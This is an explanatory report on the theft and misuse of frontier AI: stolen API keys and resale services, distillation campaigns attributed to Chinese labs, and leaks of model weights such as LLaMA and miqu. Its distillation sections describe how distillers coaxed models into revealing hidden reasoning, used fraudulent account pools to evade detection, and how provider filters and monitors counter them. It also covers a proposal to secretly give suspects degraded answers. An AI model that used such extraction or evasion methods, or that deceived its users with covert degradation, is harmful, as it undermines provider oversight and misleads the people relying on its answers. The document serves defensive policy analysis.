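| Resale services, 2025 (Sysdig) | Almost $50,000 in 4.5 days | Observed use, at estimated prices |
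| One attacker, May 2026 (Business Standard) | Nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes | Requests sent |
| Several victims, 2026 (Infosecurity Magazine) | Over $100,000 in a day, up to $1 million in total | Charges to victims' accounts |

Both 2024 figures are estimates of potential losses. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) raised the estimate partly because newer models cost more to use. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published with Mandiant on 2 November, reported actual charges of the same size.

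The 2025 figure comes from Sysdig's *LLMjacking targets DeepSeek*, a study of resale gateways whose usage records Sysdig could observe. These gateways had processed more than two billion tokens. Claude 3 Opus, the most expensive model they offered, accounted for 866 million of those tokens and nearly $39,000 of the cost. Sysdig priced every token at the average of the input and output rates. This overstates the bill if users' requests were longer than the answers, because output tokens usually cost several times more than input tokens. Sysdig also found that some gateways offered DeepSeek-R1 the day after its release in January 2025.

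These sources don't establish how common LLMjacking is. Google mentions multiple incidents without giving a number, and companies are more likely to call in Mandiant after a huge bill than after a small one. Unit 42 and Google each describe a theft that cost nearly a million dollars, and these may be the same theft. Press accounts can also exaggerate. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* says charges can reach six figures in six minutes, while Google wrote of large spikes within hours.

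Most of the figures come from companies that sell protection against such attacks, including Sysdig, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Google. Unit 42's account ends with a list of Palo Alto Networks products. The companies have a reason to publicise the largest bills, though little reason to invent any, since their customers can check them.

### Why resale pays

Resellers can charge far less than their customers' use costs, as Jet Night, the resale service in Google's report, shows. The thief who ran up nearly $1 million in charges in under eight hours, at about $2 a request, was supplying Jet Night with stolen keys. The service's $60 monthly plan would cover only 30 such requests, and it would take about 16,700 monthly subscriptions to cover $1 million. A reseller that paid its own bills would go out of business if many customers made even two of these requests a day, but a reseller with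 stolen keys only has to pay for new keys.

Two dollars is a lot for one request. At Sysdig's average price for Claude 3 Opus, which works out to $45 per million tokens, $2 buys about 44,000 tokens, or 33,000 words. Unless the stolen key gave access to a much more expensive model, Jet Night's customers were probably using the model to process long documents or large amounts of code.

Google concludes that Jet Night can only make a profit by using stolen keys, because a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250 a month. Jet Night's lower price alone doesn't prove this, since a flat-rate plan can lose money on heavy users and make it back on light ones. But Google also traced requests made with a victim's keys back to Jet Night, which is stronger evidence that the service uses stolen keys.

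Other sellers charge even less. Techzine reports resale at 40% to 60% below the retail price, and LB.ua reports discounts of up to 97%, which would cut the cost of a $200 subscription to $6. At these discounts, a seller would take in between $30,000 and $600,000 for use worth $1 million at retail. The victim loses more than the thief gains, so a theft can be worthwhile for the thief even at very low resale prices.

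ITmedia reports that the average price of an AI account on the underground forums Google watches has more than doubled in 2026, while the numbers of buyers and sellers have risen sharply. Since prices rose even with more sellers, demand has probably grown faster than supply. The mix of accounts may also have changed. Collier said that private accounts sell for little on these forums and corporate accounts for considerably more, so a larger share of corporate accounts would raise the average even if the price of each type stayed the same.

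### What a buyer gets

The model's safeguards usually still apply to someone who uses a stolen key, and Storm-2139's customers allegedly had to get past them to make their images. Attackers who control an administrator's account can switch off the victim's logs and usage alerts, according to Unit 42. This doesn't necessarily affect the provider's own records.

A stolen account is more dangerous if it has looser limits. One stolen account with OpenAI's Daybreak Red access, which unlocks a model that rarely refuses to help with advanced attacks, could be more useful to an attacker than hundreds of ordinary keys. The published reports on resale describe trade in ordinary commercial accounts and don't mention any from such restricted programmes.

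Buyers may not get the model they paid for. Unit 42 warns that some transfer stations send customers' requests to inferior models and search the conversations for sensitive data. An advertisement for a frontier model is therefore weak evidence that outsiders have access to it. Google describes Jet Night's access to the most advanced models as supposed.

Researchers know little about what buyers do with the access. About 95% of the prompts in a sample that Sysdig examined in September 2024 were role-play, in which the model acts as a character. Sysdig also found that the customers of these services included people whom AI companies had banned and people in sanctioned countries. Unit 42 believes many users of transfer stations are simply developers looking for a lower price.

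The role-play figure is reassuring only about the typical buyer in 2024. It comes from one sample, and that year's models could not find and exploit software flaws as Claude Mythos Preview could in 2026. Even a small share of harmful requests can matter when the total is large. If one in a thousand of the 500,000 requests in the Jet Night case had concerned an attack on someone's computer, that would have been 500 requests in one working day.

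There is some evidence of more dangerous use. TechRadar reports that one intruder in Google's investigation installed a hidden program on a victim's system. The program queried a language model about its instructions and then ran commands. LB.ua reports that Anthropic found cybercriminals in more than two dozen countries trying to use Claude for malicious purposes, but this count isn't limited to people with stolen access. Nobody has published an estimate of how many attacks depend on stolen keys, or how many of the attackers would have managed with a cheaper model or their own account.

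### Model servers that no provider is watching

Some companies run open-weight models on their own or rented servers. If they leave such a server open to the internet without a password, outsiders can send it requests as freely as the staff can. No AI company monitors or filters those requests, so only the server's owners could notice the intrusion.

Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes a campaign against exposed model servers in January 2026. The people behind it sold access to the servers through a marketplace called silver.inc. By the end of the month, 60% of the attack traffic came from what appeared to be a different group. That group was looking for servers that connect a model to a company's files, databases and other internal systems, which could give it a way into the rest of the company.

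Intruders can also bring their own model. Google suspects a Chinese-linked espionage group, which it calls UNC6508, of installing an open-weight model inside cloud systems it had already broken into. eSecurity Planet's *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* explains that requests to the model stayed on the victim's machines instead of going to an outside provider. According to Techzine, the group did this to avoid the monitoring on commercial APIs. The group has targeted academic, medical and military research organisations in North America, and kept access to some networks for more than a year.

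The size of the model an intruder can run depends on the hardware available. A server with one graphics card can't run the largest open-weight models, but an intruder with enough control over a cloud account can order more hardware. ITmedia describes a Mandiant case in which the intruder applied for a larger allowance of graphics chips in the victim's name, started several large machines and had an AI system work on the victim's data.

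Hijacked servers give intruders free computing power and privacy to run a model that anyone can download. They don't give access to a closed model unless the server also holds keys to one. Hijacking weakens any policy that relies on checking who rents chips, because the cloud company checks and bills the victim, not the intruder. LB.ua expects the problem to grow as more large companies run customised models on their own servers.

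### Which defences catch what

Google and Unit 42 mostly recommend defences that limit the damage from a stolen key rather than prevent its theft.

| Defence | What it catches or limits | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Short-lived keys | Use of a key after it expires | Use in the first minutes or hours, and intruders who can issue new keys |
| Least privilege: only the permissions each account needs | Use of expensive models with a key meant for a simple tool | Theft of a key that needs the expensive model |
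| Spending caps and rate limits | Very large bills | Small amounts of dangerous use |
| Alerts on newly enabled AI services | Intruders in accounts that don't normally use AI | Abuse of services the company already uses |
| Restricting keys to the company's network | Use of a copied key from elsewhere | An intruder working inside the network |
| Phishing-resistant login | Stolen passwords | Stolen API keys and active session tokens |

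Short-lived keys help if thieves need time to find a key, test it and sell it, but they help much less if thieves can use it within minutes. At the rate of the Jet Night case, about $125,000 an hour, even a key that expired after one hour could cost its owner a six-figure sum. The seven-day keys that Anthropic accepts in the lowest tier of its cyber programme would leave time for 21 thefts as long as the Jet Night one. In CrowdStrike's case, the attacker used a long-lived key to obtain temporary credentials, so issuing short-lived keys does little good while a long-lived key can still create them.

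Using a separate key for each task limits what a thief can do with a stolen one. If a company's customer-service chatbot has a key that works only with a cheap model, a thief who finds it can't use it to run a frontier model. Google therefore recommends different keys for different models and for testing and live systems. A company approved to use an advanced cyber model can also limit that permission to the two or three programs that need it, so that a key leaked from elsewhere in the company can't be used to run the model.

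Spending caps are probably the best protection against a ruinous bill, provided the thief can't remove them. Unit 42 found that attackers with a privileged developer account can, so the power to change a cap needs stronger protection than an ordinary key does. A cap that stops all use also stops the company's own work, so many customers prefer an alert. But an alert helps only if someone acts on it, and the attacker CrowdStrike described sent nearly 200,000 requests before anyone could have read an email. A rate limit slowed that attack without anyone having to step in.

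However, spending caps do little to keep a dangerous capability restricted. Suppose a thief needs 1,000 requests at $2 each to develop one attack. The $2,000 would stand out in the account of a small firm that spends $100 a month, but could go unnoticed at a company that spends $500,000. Most organisations approved for restricted cyber models are more like the second company. To catch this thief, the provider or the customer has to examine the content and origin of the requests as well as their cost.

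If a company doesn't use AI, an alert for newly enabled AI services will raise few false alarms, because nobody there should be enabling them. Google advises companies to treat any unauthorised activation as a serious security incident. Blocking the services in advance is better, if the intruder lacks the permissions to unblock them.

Some companies send all their AI requests through one gateway that stores the keys centrally, so developers never handle them. Unit 42 recommends this, and it makes unusual use easier to see. A gateway leaves fewer places where a company can leak a key, but a breach of the gateway does more harm because it can expose many keys at once. Microsoft (2026) found attackers stealing keys for several model providers from a compromised gateway in a single operation. A gateway therefore makes sense only for a company that can protect it well.

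### Who has a reason to pay for protection

The customer pays for most thefts. Unit 42 says that victims have very few ways to recover the money, and that a large bill could bankrupt a small business. According to Infor.pl, Google holds the cloud company responsible for securing the data centres and the customer responsible for securing its own logins and keys. Since the customer decides where its keys are stored and which programs can use them, it makes sense for the customer to bear part of the loss.

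Only the provider can set a default spending limit. Without one, each customer has to discover the risk and add a limit, and those who know least about the danger are the least likely to do so. The provider may earn money from stolen use if the victim pays, but it also has reasons to prevent theft, such as billing disputes, angry customers and the loss of scarce computing power to criminals. A default cap that customers could raise themselves would protect inexperienced customers but occasionally interrupt service for those whose use grows quickly.

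Neither of them suffers all the harm if a thief uses the model against someone else. A company that loses $2,000 worth of use to an attacker has little financial reason to spend $50,000 on better monitoring, even if the attacker used the model to break into a hospital. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, argues in *Google 威脅情報小組警示：LLM 劫持正興起*, an article on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, that securing these accounts protects the wider community from large numbers of cheap, automated attacks as well as saving the owners money.

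Providers of restricted models can make protection a condition of access, as Anthropic does by banning long-lived keys and OpenAI does by requiring hardware-backed passkeys. Customers who want these models have to accept the expense. Ordinary accounts have no comparable rule, although they make up most of the trade that Google and Sysdig have described. A provider that imposed strict requirements on all ordinary accounts might lose customers to a competitor that didn't, so it has less reason to impose them than it would if every provider had to meet the same standard.

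## Preventing copying through a model's outputs

Cancelling a stolen key ends the thief's access to a model, but anyone who has saved the model's answers for distillation can still train another model on them. Companies routinely use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. In 2026 Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and the US government complained that other developers, including several large Chinese companies, were distilling American models without permission and on a very large scale.

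### How one model learns from another

A developer can train one model, called the student, on answers from another, called the teacher. The developer writes or collects questions about the skills the student should gain, sends them to the teacher, and saves the answers. After removing duplicates and bad answers, such as code that fails its tests, the developer trains the student to produce the remaining answers.

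This last step works through each answer one token at a time. Suppose the teacher's next word is "therefore", and the student gives that word a probability of 10%. The training program calculates a penalty of −ln(0.10), or about 2.3, and adjusts the student's weights slightly to make the word more likely. If the student later gives it a probability of 60%, the penalty falls to −ln(0.60), or about 0.5. After thousands of answers, the student writes more like the teacher, even on new questions that resemble those in the collection.

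The set of collected outputs can be small. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation from November 2026, describes a 2024 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's reasoning model o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 training examples in two languages to train Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because the answer to one expensive query can be used repeatedly.

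A stronger model can also act as a teacher in reinforcement learning, where the student model attempts many tasks and receives a score for each attempt. The teacher can write the tasks or give the scores. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek used Claude as a grader.

### What the student gains

Distillation works best for skills that the teacher's answers demonstrate. According to The Straits Times, it can preserve selected skills in a smaller model, but it can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. The Shanghai researchers started with a 72-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had already trained, and their 10,750 examples would have been of little use without it.

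A student model may also gain skills that the questions never touch, though this is less certain. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) argues that a student picks up general reasoning, which improves its performance on almost every task. In the company's own research, a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the copied exchanges contained little about those subjects. Anthropic gives no numbers for this result, so outsiders can't judge the size of the effect. If it is large, a provider that refuses to write attacks but answers difficult programming questions may still pass on part of the ability it wants to restrict.

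### Why providers hide a model's reasoning

Many recent models write out their working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. If a student model trains only on the final answer to a hard mathematics problem, training can correct its predictions of just one or two tokens, and it may learn the answer without learning how to find it. A worked solution of 500 tokens provides 500 predictions to correct and shows the student each step. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* quotes Anthropic's view that reasoning traces are the most valuable data a distiller can get.

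Providers therefore withhold most of this text. Google usually gives users a summary of Gemini's reasoning, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). Claude returns a reference that Anthropic's servers can use to look up the full reasoning when the conversation continues. Withholding the full reasoning also prevents honest customers from checking every step the model took.

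Distillers have tried to make models repeat the hidden text in their visible answers. Anthropic says one laboratory tested more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique. Claude rejected the vast majority, but the laboratory used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. Anthropic also says DeepSeek and another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, found a way to turn its references back into the full reasoning. A defence that stops nearly every technique can still fail, since a distiller can repeat a successful one millions of times.

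### The accusations of 2026

On 12 February, Google reported that its Threat Intelligence Group had found a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts, apparently meant to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google said its systems had recognised the campaign as it happened and protected the reasoning. It blamed private companies and researchers around the world for such attempts, but named none of them. On the same day, according to TechInformed, OpenAI sent a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories.

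On 23 February Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these and DeepSeek for about 150,000. Anthropic had traced the accounts through network addresses and details attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

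In a White House memo on 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, also accused mostly China-based groups of using proxy accounts and jailbreaks to extract abilities from American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*. Kratsios conceded that the copies do not fully match the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). The day before the memo, a House committee had advanced a bill that would create a public list of the responsible organisations and allow sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

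In June, Anthropic wrote to US lawmakers accusing people affiliated with Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks, according to *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026).

On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and CISA published joint advisory AA26-251A (WaterISAC, *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). The agencies claimed that distillation was "the core, not merely a supplement" of the strategy of DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). They accused Moonshot of distilling 18 American models, and DeepSeek of using versions of Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok (CyberScoop, *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*). According to The Next Web, they wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker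 claim than saying the government directed them.

Anthropic's threat report, also from September, gives by far the largest counts. Anthropic said it had disrupted campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories since its February disclosure. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and more than 23 million to Moonshot between May and July.

| Published | Source | Accused | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
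| 12 February | Google Threat Intelligence Group | Not named | Over 100,000 prompts in one campaign |
| 23 February | Anthropic | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | Over 16 million exchanges |
| June | Anthropic's letter, in Uren | Alibaba | 28.8 million exchanges, 22 April to 5 June |
| September | Anthropic | Alibaba | Over 151 million exchanges, May to July |
| September | Anthropic | Moonshot | Over 23 million exchanges, May to July |

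The two Alibaba counts cover some of the same weeks, so they can't be added together.

Anthropic says Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's replies as coming from its own Kimi model, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of doing the same to some people who used DeepSeek's models through programming tools. One request that passed through Moonshot contained working passwords for the systems of several large Chinese companies. If Anthropic's account is accurate, these customers had reason to complain about Moonshot and DeepSeek even if they didn't object to distillation.

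### The replies, and what Chinese documents show

Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, dismissed the September advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development, according to The Next Web. None of the six companies, including Moonshot, responded to requests for comment.

Chinese officials had given a fuller answer in private in July, when US Commerce Department staff raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. The Straits Times notes that distillation is not illegal. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' output to train competitors, so the companies can accuse a distiller of breaking a contract even where no law forbids the method. The strongest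 part of the American complaint concerns fake accounts and stolen payment cards. Complaining about the copying itself is awkward for the American companies because, as CyberScoop observes, artists, authors and news organisations are suing them for training models on copyrighted work.

Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. The Straits Times reports that the practice has spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry. Companies have built software to automate it, and specialist workers prepare the training material. In an April 2025 paper, for example, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refining and scoring it before training smaller Qwen models on it. The government documents encourage distillation as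 a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but contain no instruction to distil American models. Some Chinese developers have asked their regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection of its output.

These documents are useful because the Chinese organisations wrote them before the dispute or independently of it, and the researchers had no obvious reason to invent their use of American models. They show that many people in China distil American models quite openly. They don't confirm Anthropic's counts, because using 5,000 answers for a paper is copying on a far smaller scale than a campaign of 151 million exchanges.

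### How much of a model's ability comes from copying

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying it was one of several factors, along with advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Anthropic's server logs are probably the best record anyone has of the exchanges, but Anthropic can't see how many of the answers a competitor kept after filtering, or what else went into the training. Measuring the effect of the copied answers would require training the same student model twice, with and without them, and comparing the results. Neither the counts of exchanges nor Reuters' documents provide this comparison for Qwen, Kimi or DeepSeek's models. Anthropic says its own experiments found significant gains from fewer exchanges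 than the campaigns collected. That makes a large effect plausible, but Anthropic may have used a different student model and chosen its questions differently than the competitors did.

The accusers also have an interest in the answer. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and it supports US limits on chip exports to China. In February it argued that people were wrong to see these companies' fast progress as proof that the limits don't work, because that progress depended in significant part on American models. This may be true, but it also supports the policy Anthropic wants. The US government has a similar interest, while Chinese companies have an interest in crediting their progress to their own engineers.

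The evidence for large-scale collection of model outputs is much stronger than the evidence for its effect. Several American companies and three agencies describe similar methods, and Anthropic says that other companies had seen some of the same groups on their systems. But a count of requests can't establish the advisory's claim that distillation is the core of the accused companies' strategy.

### What the answers would cost

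Even a very large collection of answers costs much less than developing a frontier model. For example, 200 million answers, somewhat more than Anthropic's count for Alibaba and Moonshot together, would total 200 billion tokens at 1,000 tokens each. At $20 per million tokens, they would cost $4 million. GPT-4's reported training cost was $78 million, nearly 20 times as much.

The cost depends heavily on the length of the answers. Answers with long reasoning could easily average 10,000 tokens, which would raise the bill to $40 million. But distillers may pay less than the official price. Uren reports that Chinese users can get Claude for 70% to 90% less through the grey market, which would reduce the $4 million to between $400,000 and $1.2 million. None of these sums includes the compute for training the student.

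The Next Web highlights a related claim in the September advisory, where the agencies say that DeepSeek's famously low training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of data it acquired through distillation. That data may not have cost much. At the illustrative rate, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February would cost $3,000. Even if the true number across all American models were a thousand times larger, the cost would be only $3 million. The $5.6 million figure also leaves out a larger amount, which is what American companies spent on building the teacher models.

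### Finding accounts that work together

A distiller's individual requests can look harmless. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Many customers might send something similar, but it becomes suspicious when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations on it. Anthropic therefore looks for accounts that share payment methods, send requests in a coordinated pattern or concentrate on the same narrow skills. It has also tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because distillers often used these to gain access.

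Alibaba's campaign shows why a limit on each account is not enough. According to Anthropic, the campaign at its peak sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 860 per account. A company that uses Claude to write software could plausibly send that many from one account. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool.

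Forwarded customer requests are even harder to detect. In one ten-day period, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 of them through 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six a day per account, and the questions came from real people doing ordinary work. A distiller can also avoid contact with the provider by buying saved conversations from transfer stations, most of whose customers aren't trying to train a model.

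Providers can find more of these networks if they share information. Anthropic discovered that some accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and the Chinese company Xiaomi, so one provider's discovery can help others targeted by the same network. Anthropic shares technical details with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. Kratsios promised in April that the government would share intelligence with companies, and the September advisory called for more such sharing.

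Uren doubts that this will achieve much. He points out that students, professors, programmers and hobbyists also pay for the grey market, so it would survive without the AI laboratories and its saved conversations would still be for sale. He thinks penalties for particular companies are more promising, but expects Washington to avoid them to protect its relations with Beijing. In June the US government held off on a plan to add more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to a trade blacklist. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that sanctions "will be on the table" for covert distillation that amounts to theft.

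### The defences Anthropic added in October

On 12 October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had reduced the data distillers collected by around 90 to 99 percent. The Tribune describes three measures. Anthropic now controls how reasoning data can move between accounts, which should make it harder to recover hidden text as Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly did. A two-stage filter blocks attempts to extract reasoning. Accounts that keep trying face usage caps, bans and charges for blocked requests.

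At the low end of the 90 to 99 percent range, distillers still get ten times as much data as at the high end. If the reduction applied equally to every exchange, a campaign of 151 million exchanges would still produce about 15 million after a 90 percent cut, nearly as many as Anthropic reported for three laboratories in February, and 1.5 million after a 99 percent cut. The reduction is in the number of reasoning tokens that distillers extract, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, so it doesn't show how many ordinary answers they still get. Anthropic made the measurement itself, and the result would omit any extraction it failed to notice.

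Anthropic says its filter wrongly flags less than 0.1% of harmless traffic. If that rate applies to individual requests, a customer who sends a million harmless requests could have up to 1,000 of them blocked. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports that Anthropic can charge for blocked requests even when they are legitimate. Charging for blocked requests makes it expensive for a distiller to test thousands of techniques, but it is hard to justify charging a customer for the filter's mistake.

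The defences also cost Anthropic money. The Tribune reports that the company has turned away trillions of tokens of traffic from malicious networks. At $20 per million tokens, each trillion would bring in $20 million at full price. A provider that needed the revenue would have a reason to check its traffic less carefully.

### Giving suspects worse answers in secret

When a provider blocks an account, the distiller knows at once and can switch to another. The September advisory therefore suggests that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them, while informing legitimate researchers. The distiller might then train on flawed data for weeks before noticing that the student model had got worse. Google Threat Intelligence Group says Google already uses defences that can worsen student models' performance, but doesn't explain how they work.

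The Next Web objects that the provider would be acting on suspicion, and that each customer it wrongly suspected would get worse answers with no way of knowing. A customer whose request is refused can complain or use another model, but one who receives subtly flawed code may put it into a product. The provider also couldn't rely on customers to report mistakes they didn't know about.

The objection is stronger when a company forwards its customers' requests to another company's model. If Anthropic had altered its answers to Moonshot's accounts, the altered answers would have gone first to Moonshot's customers, who believed they were using Kimi and had not tried to copy anything. A user whose key has been stolen could also receive altered answers if the provider marked the whole account as suspicious.

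Some changes are less troubling. Shortening the summary of a model's reasoning gives a distiller less to train on but leaves the final answer correct. Open refusals and limits on speed at least let an honest customer see that something is wrong. A provider that went further would need to be very sure that the customer was copying its model, and when it was that sure, it would usually also have enough evidence to close the account.

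### Whether safeguards survive the copying

Most of a provider's protections do not carry over when someone distils its model. Filters and monitoring run on the provider's computers and are not part of the answers used to train the new model. The original model's tendency to refuse harmful requests could carry over if the training examples included refusals, but a developer that wants useful answers has good reason to remove them. Anthropic says that Claude's safeguards do not transfer.

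The student model's developer can choose which safeguards to add. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek used Claude to write inoffensive replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects. A company could use the same method to teach a model to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks. But if the company publishes the model's weights, anyone with modest resources can train it to stop refusing.

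Anthropic's main example of the danger is GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.AI. Anthropic says Z.AI distilled the cyber abilities of leading American models while developing it. Z.AI did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment. The Tribune reports that a US standards centre assessed GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity so far, able to build complete working attacks. The assessment does not show how much the model could have done without the copied answers.

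Limiting access to a model seems to make it harder to distil. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, neither of which is open to the public. But according to CyberScoop, the September advisory accuses Moonshot of distilling Fable 5, their public counterpart. Fable 5's safeguards may have stopped Moonshot from collecting working attacks, but Moonshot could still collect ordinary code and other harmless answers from a model of similar ability. If general reasoning transfers as well as Anthropic believes, a provider that makes such a model public has to protect those harmless answers too.

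## Keeping the weights from leaking or being stolen

Someone who copies a model's weights gets the model itself, not the imitation that distillation produces. Developers have lost control of several models this way since 2022. In at least one case, the person responsible worked for a customer the developer had trusted with the weights.

### Why weights are an unusual secret

Weights are expensive to produce but cost almost nothing to copy. A stolen jet engine design is of little use without a factory, special alloys and experienced engineers, but anyone with suitable chips can run stolen weights. The developer can't cancel them as it could a stolen password, so a leaked model stays useful until better ones replace it.

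In other ways, weights are easier to protect than most of what an AI company knows. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that research insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and a brief conversation can be enough to give some away. According to RAND, a model's architecture is also small enough for an engineer to remember. But nobody can memorise a trillion weights, so a thief has to send them over a network or carry them out on a storage device, and a company can watch for both. Most people who work with a model also need only its answers, not the file itself.

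Because a leak is permanent, the number of people who hold a copy matters even more than the number with accounts. Suppose again that each holder independently has a 0.1% chance (an invented rate) of losing control of the file in a year.

| People holding the weights | Chance of a leak in one year | Chance of a leak in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 33% | 86% |
| 50 | 5% | 22% |
| 20 | 2% | 10% |

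A provider can close a compromised account and carry on, but once one holder leaks the weights, the other 399 can't contain the leak by being careful.

### Three models that got out

Copies of the image model from NovelAI, a subscription service that generates stories and images, began to circulate in October 2022. People usually attribute the leak to a break-in, but the complaints that the service's owner, Anlatan, sent to websites do not explain how anyone got in. Anlatan asked GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to remove several collections of files that it said helped people use its software unlawfully. It was the second time Anlatan had caught one user distributing its model and development code.

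*anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, a page in Japanese posted by a user on Hugging Face, reproduces further complaints that Anlatan made to Google, including one dated 12 November 2022. In one case, someone was distributing the leaked model through Colab, Google's service for running code online. Google's complaint form wouldn't accept a Colab address, so the complaint lists a Google Drive address. The user also suspected that Anything v3.0, a free image model, infringed Anlatan's copyright.

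On 24 February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to selected researchers at institutions, government agencies and non-governmental organisations. They had to apply and accept a non-commercial licence, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The largest of the four versions had 65 billion parameters, and LLaMA outperformed GPT-3 on all 20 tasks in Meta's comparison. A week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the whole package on 4chan, an anonymous message board.

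CyberScoop reported that the link spread quickly, and that someone asked Meta to add a download link to its own GitHub page for the model. Other users put copies on GitHub and on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. Meta responded with takedown requests. In one, Meta called a copy on GitHub "unauthorized distribution" and copyright infringement, according to Vice, and that copy went offline. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, warned users not to upload the weights.

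The press accounts don't identify the person who posted the link, but an approved researcher is the most likely source. Some people may have obtained the files without the torrent. A developer known as shawwn told The Verge on 6 March that he had downloaded LLaMA from Facebook rather than 4chan.

The source of the third leak is clearer. On about 28 January 2024, an account called "Miqu Dev" posted a language model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. VentureBeat reported that the model came close to GPT-4 on one test, EQ-Bench. The Decoder reported that it equalled or beat Mixtral, Mistral's best published model at the time, in most of the early community tests.

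Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that miqu was one of his company's models. He said "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked it. Mistral had built the model quickly by retraining Meta's Llama 2, so that the company could start working with a few selected customers. Mensch said Mistral had distributed it "quite openly". The leaked copy was quantised, meaning Mistral had stored each weight with fewer digits to make the file smaller.

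Mensch left a comment suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", but didn't demand that Hugging Face remove the model. The replies on Hugging Face mostly praised him, and many asked him to publish the full-precision version as well. One user said the model answered short questions in under a minute on a rented server that cost $30 a month.

Mensch also said that the leaked copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can identify where a file came from. He didn't say whether Mistral used it to trace the leak. Giving each customer a differently marked copy may deter employees who expect to be caught, but it doesn't stop other people from using a leaked copy.

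The two leaks RAND counts are LLaMA and miqu. Neither appears to have required hacking, and Meta and Mistral could have given the same people access through an API instead.

### Losses that did not include a model's weights

NovelAI's model may well have been stolen, but it was an image generator from a small company. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. The better-known security failures at frontier developers since then did not involve stolen weights, and neither did an older criminal case at Google.

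At the end of March 2026, Anthropic accidentally released the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant. CPO Magazine's *Taking Stock of the Anthropic Source Code Leak* reports that "human error" during a software update exposed about 2,000 internal files containing some 500,000 lines of code. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) calls the release a packaging error. Anthropic said that neither the weights nor any customer data had leaked, according to Futurism's *Rules For Thee*.

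Claude Code is a program that sends requests to a Claude model and carries out the model's instructions on the user's computer. A competitor with the source code can study and copy the methods Anthropic's engineers used to make the model work on long tasks by itself. But the code doesn't include the model, so to run it the competitor still needs either a different model or an account with Anthropic.

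In 2024 the US Justice Department charged Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, with stealing trade secrets about AI and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios. Such secrets might help a company train better models, but it would still have to pay for the training. The case is more useful as a warning about insiders, who don't need to break in to get confidential information they already have permission to see.

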